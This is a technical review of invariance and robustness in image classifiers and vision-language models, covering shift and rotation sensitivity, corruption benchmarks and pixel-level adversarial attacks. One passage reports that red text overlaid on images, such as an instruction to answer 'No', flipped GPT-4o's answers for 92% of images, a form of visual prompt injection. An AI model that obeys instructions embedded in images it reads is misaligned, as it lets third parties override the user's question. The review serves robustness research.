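The average over the 15 corruptions is called the mean corruption error. It was 100 for AlexNet by definition and 76.7 for ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on clean photographs. The published scores imply that corruption raised the average error rate from 43.5% to about 79% for AlexNet and from 23.9% to about 61% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 therefore lost slightly more accuracy, 37 points compared with 35. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs.

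ImageNet-P measures whether predictions stay the same. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel at a time. With m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is:

FP = [1 / (m(n − 1))] Σ_i Σ_j 1[f(x_j) ≠ f(x_(j−1))], for sequences i from 1 to m and frames j from 2 to n

The indicator term equals 1 when neighbouring frames of a sequence receive different labels and 0 otherwise. Three label changes in a 31-frame sequence give a flip probability of 3/30, or 10%. For noise, each frame's label is compared with that of the clean first frame instead of the previous frame. The paper defines "flip rate" as a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. The table converts those ratios back into flip probabilities.

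| Network | Mean corruption error | Flips, one-pixel shift | Flips, rotation | Flips, rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 11.0% | 13.1% | 23.5% |
| VGG-19 | 88.9 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 11.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 6.9% | 8.6% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 4.8% | 6.8% | 11.3% |

The 4.8% for ResNet-50 is close to the 5.5% to 6.1% that other teams measured for one-pixel crop shifts. VGG-19 was less robust to corruptions than ResNet-18, but its labels flipped less often under all three geometric changes. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence of stability under shifts. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C contains no shifts or rotations.

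Some methods improved one kind of robustness but not another. Networks that process an image at several scales at once reduced the mean corruption error to about 73 but did not noticeably improve results on ImageNet-P. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against pixel attacks, reduced flips by 41% in a ResNet-50 tested on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, even though other researchers soon found attacks that defeated it. This reduction doesn't contradict the results for worst-case rotations, because the frames of ImageNet-P differ only slightly and the score averages over all of them.

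Scores on ImageNet-C have since improved. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large model, trained without labels, that was more robust to these corruptions than the other leading models it was compared with. Some widely used models are still sensitive to noise. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly reduced CLIP's accuracy from the third severity level upwards.

Newer benchmarks apply the same formula to models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 corruptions and a newer reference model, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2019. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-30B did best, making 62.9% as many errors as the reference model. The ranking changed when the benchmark measured how much each model's performance dropped from its own level on uncorrupted images. AlexNet and ResNet-50 illustrate the same problem.

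### How shift invariance can help an attacker

Stability under shifts can make pixel attacks easier. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two classes of one image each. One image is a white dot on a grey background, and the other is the same except that the dot is black. Grey pixels have the value 0, white 1 and black −1.

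A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. If it doesn't have to be invariant, it can put all its weight on the dot. An attacker then has to change that pixel by 1, turning the dot grey, to reach the boundary between the classes.

A shift-invariant classifier has to recognise the dot anywhere in the picture, under cyclic shifts. The best it can do is weight all d pixels equally, so only the total brightness matters, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. An attacker can bring the white dot's total to zero by darkening every pixel by 1/d. The overall size of this change is:

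√(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d

For an image 28 pixels wide and 28 high, d is 784. The attack has size 1/28 instead of 1, and it darkens each pixel by about a sixth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Anyone looking at the picture would still see a white dot.

Singla and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide, two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling learns the same rule. Convolutional networks of ordinary size also followed the 1/√d prediction closely.

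They then trained networks on MNIST that differed only in how much cyclic padding surrounded the image. Consistency under shifts was 18% without padding and 98% with the most padding, and the more consistent networks were less robust to pixel attacks. Similarly, among larger networks, AlexNet was less consistent and more robust than the other ImageNet networks, and two vision transformers were less consistent and more robust than two ResNets. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the larger networks differ in many other ways.

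Whether shift invariance makes a network more vulnerable to pixel attacks depends on the data. When each class contained 50 random, mutually perpendicular patterns, the average successful attack had size 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. When the classes contained waves of different frequencies, the sizes were 0.129 and 0.272, so the shift-invariant network was more robust. Shifting a random pattern produces many new patterns, which can bring the two classes closer together. Shifting a wave only produces a mixture of the sine and cosine waves of that frequency, which the class already contains.

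### Rotations and pixel attacks

In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues tested whether training for random rotations conflicts with training against pixel attacks. The table gives accuracy for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 8/255 and rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Unchanged images | Random rotation | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
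| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotated images | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, then rotated images | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotated images, then adversarial | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Both at once | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotated images, then both with gradually increasing difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Training for one kind of robustness and then the other erased the first. Combining the two kinds of training preserved some of each kind of robustness but greatly reduced accuracy, and raising the difficulty gradually recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

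In the table, adversarial training left accuracy on rotated images almost unchanged, and an ordinary network had no robustness to attacks of this strength for rotation training to reduce. The table therefore does not show that either kind of training harms the other kind of robustness. The evidence for direct harm comes from other measurements by Kamath and colleagues. Networks trained on larger rotations were fooled more often by weaker attacks and had a smaller average distance to the decision boundary. Those trained against stronger attacks kept the same label for fewer images after a random rotation.

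They also proved a trade-off in an artificial task. One input value matches the label with probability p. Each of the others is weakly related to the label, and a rotation rearranges them. If p is 0.9, a classifier that uses only the first value is 90% accurate on both rotated and attacked inputs, and the theorem implies that no classifier can exceed 90% on both. To do better on rotated inputs, a classifier has to use the weak values, which an attacker can reverse with small changes. The result shows that a conflict can be unavoidable, but it doesn't show that one occurs with photographs.

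Some newer results are more favourable. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to convolutional networks, which improved accuracy under pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The best version passed ordinary and equivariant features to the classifier side by side, so its output did not have to be invariant. This may explain why the results differ from those of Kamath, whose networks learned to give the same label at every angle.

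Wang and colleagues' theory is less convincing than their experiment. They prove that the margin's gradient has the same size for an image and its rotated copies, but that size can be large. They also acknowledge that equivariant networks remain susceptible to attacks whose pixel changes don't resemble a rotation.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) examines how much accuracy a classifier must give up to resist pixel attacks. For two classes and a sufficiently flexible classifier, it proves that the decision boundary needs to move by at most an amount proportional to √ε, where ε is the attack strength, or to ε if the ideal boundary is smooth enough. The movement needed therefore shrinks to zero as attacks get weaker. The theorem does not cover rotations or shifts, so it leaves open how much accuracy a classifier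 must give up to resist both pixel attacks and these transformations.

### When the label should change

All these tests assume that the transformation leaves the correct label unchanged. Rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn breaks that assumption because it produces a 9. On a test set with equal numbers of 6s and 9s, half turns would change every prediction of a perfect classifier, giving it a flip rate of 100%. A classifier that always answers "6" would have a flip rate of zero but be right only half the time.

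A network is excessively invariant if it is insensitive to changes that alter an image's true class. To demonstrate this, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from output to image. Its output consists of 1,000 class scores and a remainder that is not used for classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first.

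This classifier had an error rate of 29.5%, about the same as a ResNet-18, so it wasn't simply a poor network. A gradient search found similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which a network can minimize by using only enough of the evidence to predict the label. They propose adding a loss that penalizes information about the label left in the remainder.

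Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss a change of class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this by asking 40 people to label MNIST digits that had been altered to resemble another class, such as a 3 turned into a 5.

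One of the classifiers had a proven accuracy of 87% on the test digits, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits altered automatically within this limit, it kept the original label for 96% but agreed with the human judges on only 63%. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the judges on 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size never alter the true class.

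When people assigned an automatically altered digit to a new class, an undefended network gave the same label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training improved agreement with people, but not to the undefended level.

Choosing a better limit would not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple and compared this change with imperceptible random noise of the same overall size. A network whose output stays the same under every change of that size misclassifies the pineapple, while one trained to be robust only to smaller changes may misclassify images with harmless noise. They proved that finding a distance measure that always separates harmless changes from changes of class is as hard as classifying the images perfectly.

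### Claims that a sensitivity figure can support

A low flip rate is evidence of robustness only for the transformation, range and kind of image tested. Even cyclic and crop shifts need separate tests. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) notes that natural images follow cyclic symmetry only approximately, partly because of border effects.

Worst-case robustness over a grid supports a broader claim than a low average flip rate, but neither figure replaces a test with pixel attacks.

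A stable prediction can also be wrong. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes images that an attack had altered to make the network predict a chosen wrong label. Most of them kept this label about 95% of the time under the random augmentations used in training. For a second group, whose attacks relied less on features the network had learned from the data, the same augmentations restored the correct label in about 86% of cases. Checking stability would therefore detect many attacks of the second kind but few of the first.

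Showing that a network is usefully robust requires measuring its accuracy on the transformed images as well as its flip rate. It also requires testing the network on changes that should alter the label, such as redrawing a 3 as a 5, because a network that ignores those changes looks perfectly stable.

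## Sensitivity in models trained on very large datasets

If networks are stable on images that resemble their training data, a large and varied enough training set might make every realistic image and its shifted copies typical. According to Shifman and Weiss, Gunasekar argued in 2022 that with extremely large datasets, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself".

Most models trained at this scale process images with a vision transformer, which turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a token. A vision-language model passes these tokens and a question to a language model, which writes an answer.

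Of the image models compared below, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and the alias-free network are convolutional, while DINOv2 and the plain vision transformer are not. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images, and Shifman and Weiss group it with the large-scale models, which usually use transformers. The open vision-language models (Qwen, LLaVA, InternVL, Phi and Gemma) also use vision transformers. OpenAI and Google have not published the full designs of GPT-4o and Gemini.

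Vision transformers cut an image into a grid of patches, which works like a large stride because the patches contain the same pixels as before only after the image moves by a full patch width. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this grid as a distinct source of aliasing and averages predictions over several grid positions. Michaeli and Soudry describe vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks, but Gruver and colleagues found no clear difference between the two at equal accuracy.

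### Stable labels and unstable representations

Shifman and Weiss used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible in every crop, and shifted the crop window to imitate a slight turn of the camera. They checked whether the shift changed the predicted class and whether it changed the representation, which is the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that a network computes before the final classifier. To decide whether a change in the representation mattered, they used it to search 1,300 other photographs of the same class for the most similar one. They counted the representation as stable if the search returned the same photograph before and after the shift.

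The table gives the results for one-pixel shifts. The "random" columns give consistency, and the "every" columns give worst-case robustness.

| Model | Accuracy | Class, random | Class, every | Retrieved image, random | Retrieved image, every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | 76.2% | – | – | 71.0% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.4% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 78.3% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 83.1% | 59.2% |
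| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.4% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free network | 74.9% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

Under random one-pixel shifts, DINOv2 kept the same class 97.6% of the time and the same retrieved image 84.8% of the time. The class stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 93.4% of photographs, but the retrieved image did so for only 62.4%.

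The rest of the gap arises because a class label is a much coarser output than a retrieved image. Suppose a photograph of a golf ball has a similarity of 0.81 to one golf-ball picture, 0.80 to a second and 0.40 to the nearest picture of anything else. A shift that lowers the first similarity by 0.02 changes the retrieved image but not the label. Because such small differences in similarity can decide which image is retrieved, a changed result does not prove that the representation moved far. The change still matters to anyone who uses the representation directly, for example to search a photo collection. A perfectly stable representation guarantees a stable label, but the label can also stay the same when the representation changes.

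These results do not support the idea that more training data alone makes a model stable. ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, was at least as stable as DINOv2 on all four measures. OpenCLIP, trained on more than a thousand times as many images, was less stable than ConvNeXt-L on all four. The comparison is not controlled, because the models also differ in size, design and training method. The test photographs also come from the same source as ConvNeXt's training data, so they may be more typical for ConvNeXt than for OpenCLIP. But they are centred photographs of common objects, which should be easy for a model trained on billions of pictures.

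The alias-free network was the most stable, although its formal guarantee covers only cyclic shifts. Its lead was largest on the retrieval test, where accuracy contributes less to stability. It retrieved the same image under every shift of up to nine pixels for 55.0% of photographs, compared with 29.1% for ConvNeXt-L and 26.9% for DINOv2.

### Choosing the crop with a fixed score

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that leaves the network as it is and stabilises its input instead. It works on any trained classifier:

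1. List every window of a fixed size in the image.
2. Give each window a score that depends only on its pixels.
3. Discard windows at the edge and windows that do not score higher than all eight of their neighbours.
4. Run the network on the highest-scoring window that remains.

When the camera turns slightly, most windows remain in the picture, shifted by one pixel. If the same window is selected again, the network receives exactly the same pixels and gives the same output. The window does not have to be well centred on the object. Shifman and Weiss tried two scores for selecting the window. The first multiplies the window by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after division by a constant. The second uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to bright or dark regions of a certain size.

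The guarantee comes from counting windows. Let the image be n pixels wide and the window k pixels wide, which gives N = n − k + 1 positions in each direction. If the winning window is equally likely to be at any position, then for shifts of up to Δ pixels:

worst-case robustness ≥ ((N − 2Δ) / (N + 2Δ))²

For 140-pixel windows in a 224-pixel image, N is 85. The versions of the image shifted by up to one pixel contain 87 × 87 different windows in total, and 83 × 83 of these appear in every version. If the best of all the windows is a shared one, it is selected in every version. The probability that the best window is shared is (83/87)², or 91.0%.

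In the experiments, DINOv2 exceeded the guarantee because two different windows often lead to the same output. With the random score, its retrieved image stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 94.7% of photographs, and its label stayed the same for 98.7%. The guarantee weakens quickly for larger shifts, falling to 42.3% at nine pixels, where the measured figure for retrieval was 61.5%.

The loss in accuracy depends on the network. DINOv2 lost about 1.5 points, falling from 84.1% to 82.7% with the random score and 82.4% with the Mexican hat. ConvNeXt-L lost about five, falling from 83.5% to 78.1% and 78.9% respectively. A 140-pixel window contains only 39% of the image's area, and some networks rely on the rest more than others. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the method instead selects the usual 224-pixel window from a 256-pixel image, but by their formula the guarantee for one-pixel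 shifts would then be only 78%.

If the windows wrap around the edges, the method is exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, and DINOv2 keeps an accuracy of 83.9%. The method does not cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel. The network itself is no less sensitive, so any other change to the pixels can still alter the output. Faint noise could also change which window is selected, because the random score keeps only a remainder and therefore jumps after tiny changes in brightness.

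### Questions about shifted images

Vision-language models produce answers instead of class labels, so a stability test has to compare answers. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) changed each image slightly in 27 ways and asked the same question about each version. Eight of the changes were cyclic shifts of 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels to the left or right.

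In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly agreed that a picture showed two monarch butterflies, then answered "no" after a two-pixel shift. Its probability for "yes" varied widely as the picture moved, instead of staying near 0.5.

The main test used NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 samples. Each question comes with two images that require different answers, so a model cannot succeed by ignoring the images. The table covers only shifts.

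| Model | Shifts that changed the answer | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |

The changes are concentrated in a minority of images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a flip rate of 6% over eight shifts, but only 17% of images were affected. For those images, the model's answer changed under about three of the eight shifts on average.

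Small differences between the models mean little. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini on only 560 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the last column. Models that run on a company's servers can also answer the same question differently when asked again, which would inflate their figures. LLaVA's apparent stability may come partly from its preprocessing, which shrinks images to 336 × 336 pixels, so a four-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes a shift of about 1.3 pixels.

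The overall totals are much higher than these figures, but they include six changes that add red text across the picture, such as an instruction to answer "No". This text changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of images, so we can infer almost nothing about shifts from that model's total of 93%.

On SeedBench, a broader set of questions, shifts affected 31% of the images with questions about counting objects or reading text, but only 14% of those with questions about the whole scene. Counting and reading depend on small details, which a shift can move from one patch to another.

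### Stable answers are more often correct

To measure stability for a single image, Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate the entropy of its answers:

H = −Σ_a p_a log p_a

Here p_a is the share of versions that received answer a. If all versions receive the same answer, H is 0 and the image counts as stable. If seven of nine versions receive "yes" and two receive "no", H is 0.53 with natural logarithms.

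Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Among the 71% of samples that were stable under the visual changes, it answered 88% correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 56% of the unstable samples correctly, which is close to guessing between two answers. When Rosenfeld and colleagues also required stability under rephrasing the question and translating it into other languages, accuracy rose to 91%, but only 43% of samples qualified.

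Rosenfeld and colleagues write in their introduction that stability and accuracy are negatively correlated, but their results show a positive correlation. They probably meant entropy, which is high when a model is unstable.

Confidence could explain much of this relation, as it could in classifiers. Visual stability correlated with the model's confidence at 0.76. Rosenfeld and colleagues controlled for confidence when they compared stability under visual changes with stability under rephrasing, and about 28% of the shared information remained. They did not use the same control to test whether stability predicts correct answers better than confidence does.

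A linear classifier also used records of which samples were stable in small open models to predict whether a larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had answered correctly. When 92% of the answers it marked as correct were correct, the classifier identified 40% of all Gemini's correct answers. Using Gemini's own confidence instead identified 21% at the same precision.

The result is useful to anyone who cannot see inside a closed model, but the improvement is smaller than it sounds. Gemini was right 82% of the time, so marking every answer as correct would already give 82% precision. The classifier also learned from examples of Gemini's right and wrong answers, which raw confidence does not use. The classifier may mainly have learned which questions are hard for every model. That would be consistent with the typicality hypothesis if the hard images are rare in all the training sets. However, ambiguous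 questions would produce the same pattern, and Rosenfeld and colleagues did not measure typicality.

### Larger models and hidden drift

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same range of cyclic shifts to newer open models. It compared the probabilities a model assigned to the listed options instead of letting the model write an answer, so random variation in wording could not cause a flip.

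On 14,000 SEEDBench samples, 6.2% of shifts changed the answer of Qwen3-VL-2B, and 16.8% of images had at least one changed answer. These figures are almost the same as those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although that model was tested on a different benchmark. Measuring only accuracy would have shown hardly any of this instability. In one run of 27,944 trials on 3,500 images, shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points.

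A shift could change the right answer to some questions, such as what is at the left edge of the image. To check whether such cases explain the flips, Wani and colleagues altered 100 images from another dataset in ways that cannot move anything. Blur changed 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, so flips are common even when the right answer cannot have changed.

Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate but no more stable. Their totals for different sizes of Qwen3-VL include text overlays, so the Gemma-3 results are better evidence about shifts. The Gemma-3 model with 12 billion weights was more accurate on SEEDBench than the one with 4 billion (53% against 47%), but its flip rate under shifts was also higher (14.5% against 9.7%), as was the share of affected images (35.5% against 22.9%). On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the share rose less, from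 19.8% to 23.4%.

The Gemma results need some caution because the paper reports 47% accuracy for the smaller model on SEEDBench, but its separate counts of right and wrong answers imply 23%, about what guessing among four options would achieve. The flip rates may still be sound, since they do not depend on the correct label. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the larger model was more stable, with 17% of images affected compared with 24% for the smaller one. Together, these comparisons show neither a dependable benefit nor a harm from size.

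Wani and colleagues also looked for representation drift, meaning a change in a model's internal state that leaves its answer the same. They measured the cosine similarity between the last layer's activations for the original and changed images, taken just before the model begins its answer. With an open question, the similarity averaged 0.989 for shifts, 0.963 for rotations and 0.866 for overlaid text.

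To judge whether such a drift is large, they compared it with the distance between unrelated images, averaging the internal state over a freely written answer. On average, shifts moved the representation by 4.1% of that distance, rotations by 8.8% and overlaid text by 77.7%. The warning that a stable answer can hide a very different internal state therefore applies mainly to overlaid text, although the effect of shifts varied greatly between images.

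A small drift is compatible with the unstable retrieval that Shifman and Weiss found. 1,300 photographs of one class lie much closer together than unrelated images do, so a movement that is tiny compared with the distance between unrelated images can change which photograph is the nearest neighbour.

It is less clear whether the distance an image change moves a model's internal state predicts whether the answer will change. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that image changes that altered the answer moved the internal state further, on average, at every layer than those that did not. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the average distances were almost equal (15.2 when the answer changed and 15.6 when it did not), but the directions differed. The two teams used different models and image changes. Direction should matter because the answer can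 change only if the movement narrows the gap between competing answers.

### Models of 2026

Jung and colleagues tested more recent models, changing exposure instead of shifting the images. They brightened or darkened physics pictures by about half a photographic stop, tried 15 versions of each, and counted the questions for which a model's answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Questions with a changed answer |
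|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

More accurate models changed their answers less often, but accuracy does not fully explain the differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were almost equally accurate, yet Claude changed its answers on more than twice as many questions. The models also tended to change their answers on the same questions. Of the 41 questions on which GPT-5.5 changed its answer, Qwen3-VL-8B also did so on 31, whereas about 20 would be expected if the two models' changes were unrelated.

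The same study includes one geometric change, a rotation of medical images by 1.5 to 4 degrees. Rotation changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answer for 57% of 192 images and Gemma-3-12B's for 63% of 200. These figures are close to worst-case, because Jung and colleagues tried up to 15 rotations of each image to find one that changed the answer.

Models that reason in writing have a further source of instability, because they choose their answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and each choice affects all the later ones. Given two nearly identical images of one robot scene, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the same text until it chose "a" for one and "another" for the other, and it then reached different conclusions. Jung and colleagues examined the points where such pairs of texts first differed. At 93% of these points, the probabilities of the two leading candidates for the next word differed by less than 0.3,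 compared with 12% of other points.

The margin therefore still matters, but at every word of the text, not only at the final answer. Suppose a slight change in the image has a 0.1% chance of altering each word in a 200-word explanation. The chance of altering at least one word is then 18%. Many of these alterations will be harmless, but some can flip the answer even if the model states it with near certainty. This may be why Jung and colleagues found that the margin on the original image hardly predicted which answers would flip.

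One proposed correction intervenes only at words where the model's top candidates are nearly tied. It removes the part of the model's internal state that typically changes when an answer flips. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this restored the original answer for 45% to 67% of flipped inputs, depending on the task, but it also changed 6% to 20% of the answers to unaltered images. Restoring the original answer makes the model more stable but not necessarily more accurate, since that answer may have been wrong.

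*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured a related kind of consistency in the leading models of November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people and form groups of four close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try, and it would be expected to answer all four variants correctly four times in a row in 92.4% of the groups. For the other models in the top five, this expected share ranged from 80.5% to 86.9%.

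Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across 18 models, and more reasoning helped much less with them than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort improved its score by 42.4 points on groups of mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3.1 points on visual groups.

These failure rates do not measure transformation sensitivity, because a variant may have a different correct answer from the original, in which case a model that always gives the same reply would fail. Kelly and colleagues also kept only variants that had caused an error in at least one of a panel of earlier models, which makes the failure rates higher than in ordinary use.

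Their repeated trials expose a gap in the studies of shifted images. On average, about half of the shortfall in the strictest score came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others, with the same input. If a model varies in this way, the shift may not be what changed its answer. An experimenter can account for this by also running the unshifted image several times and counting only the flips above that baseline. Neither Kelly and colleagues nor Jung and colleagues shifted their images, so their results don't show whether the leading models of 2026 are still as sensitive to shifts of a few pixels as GPT-4o was.
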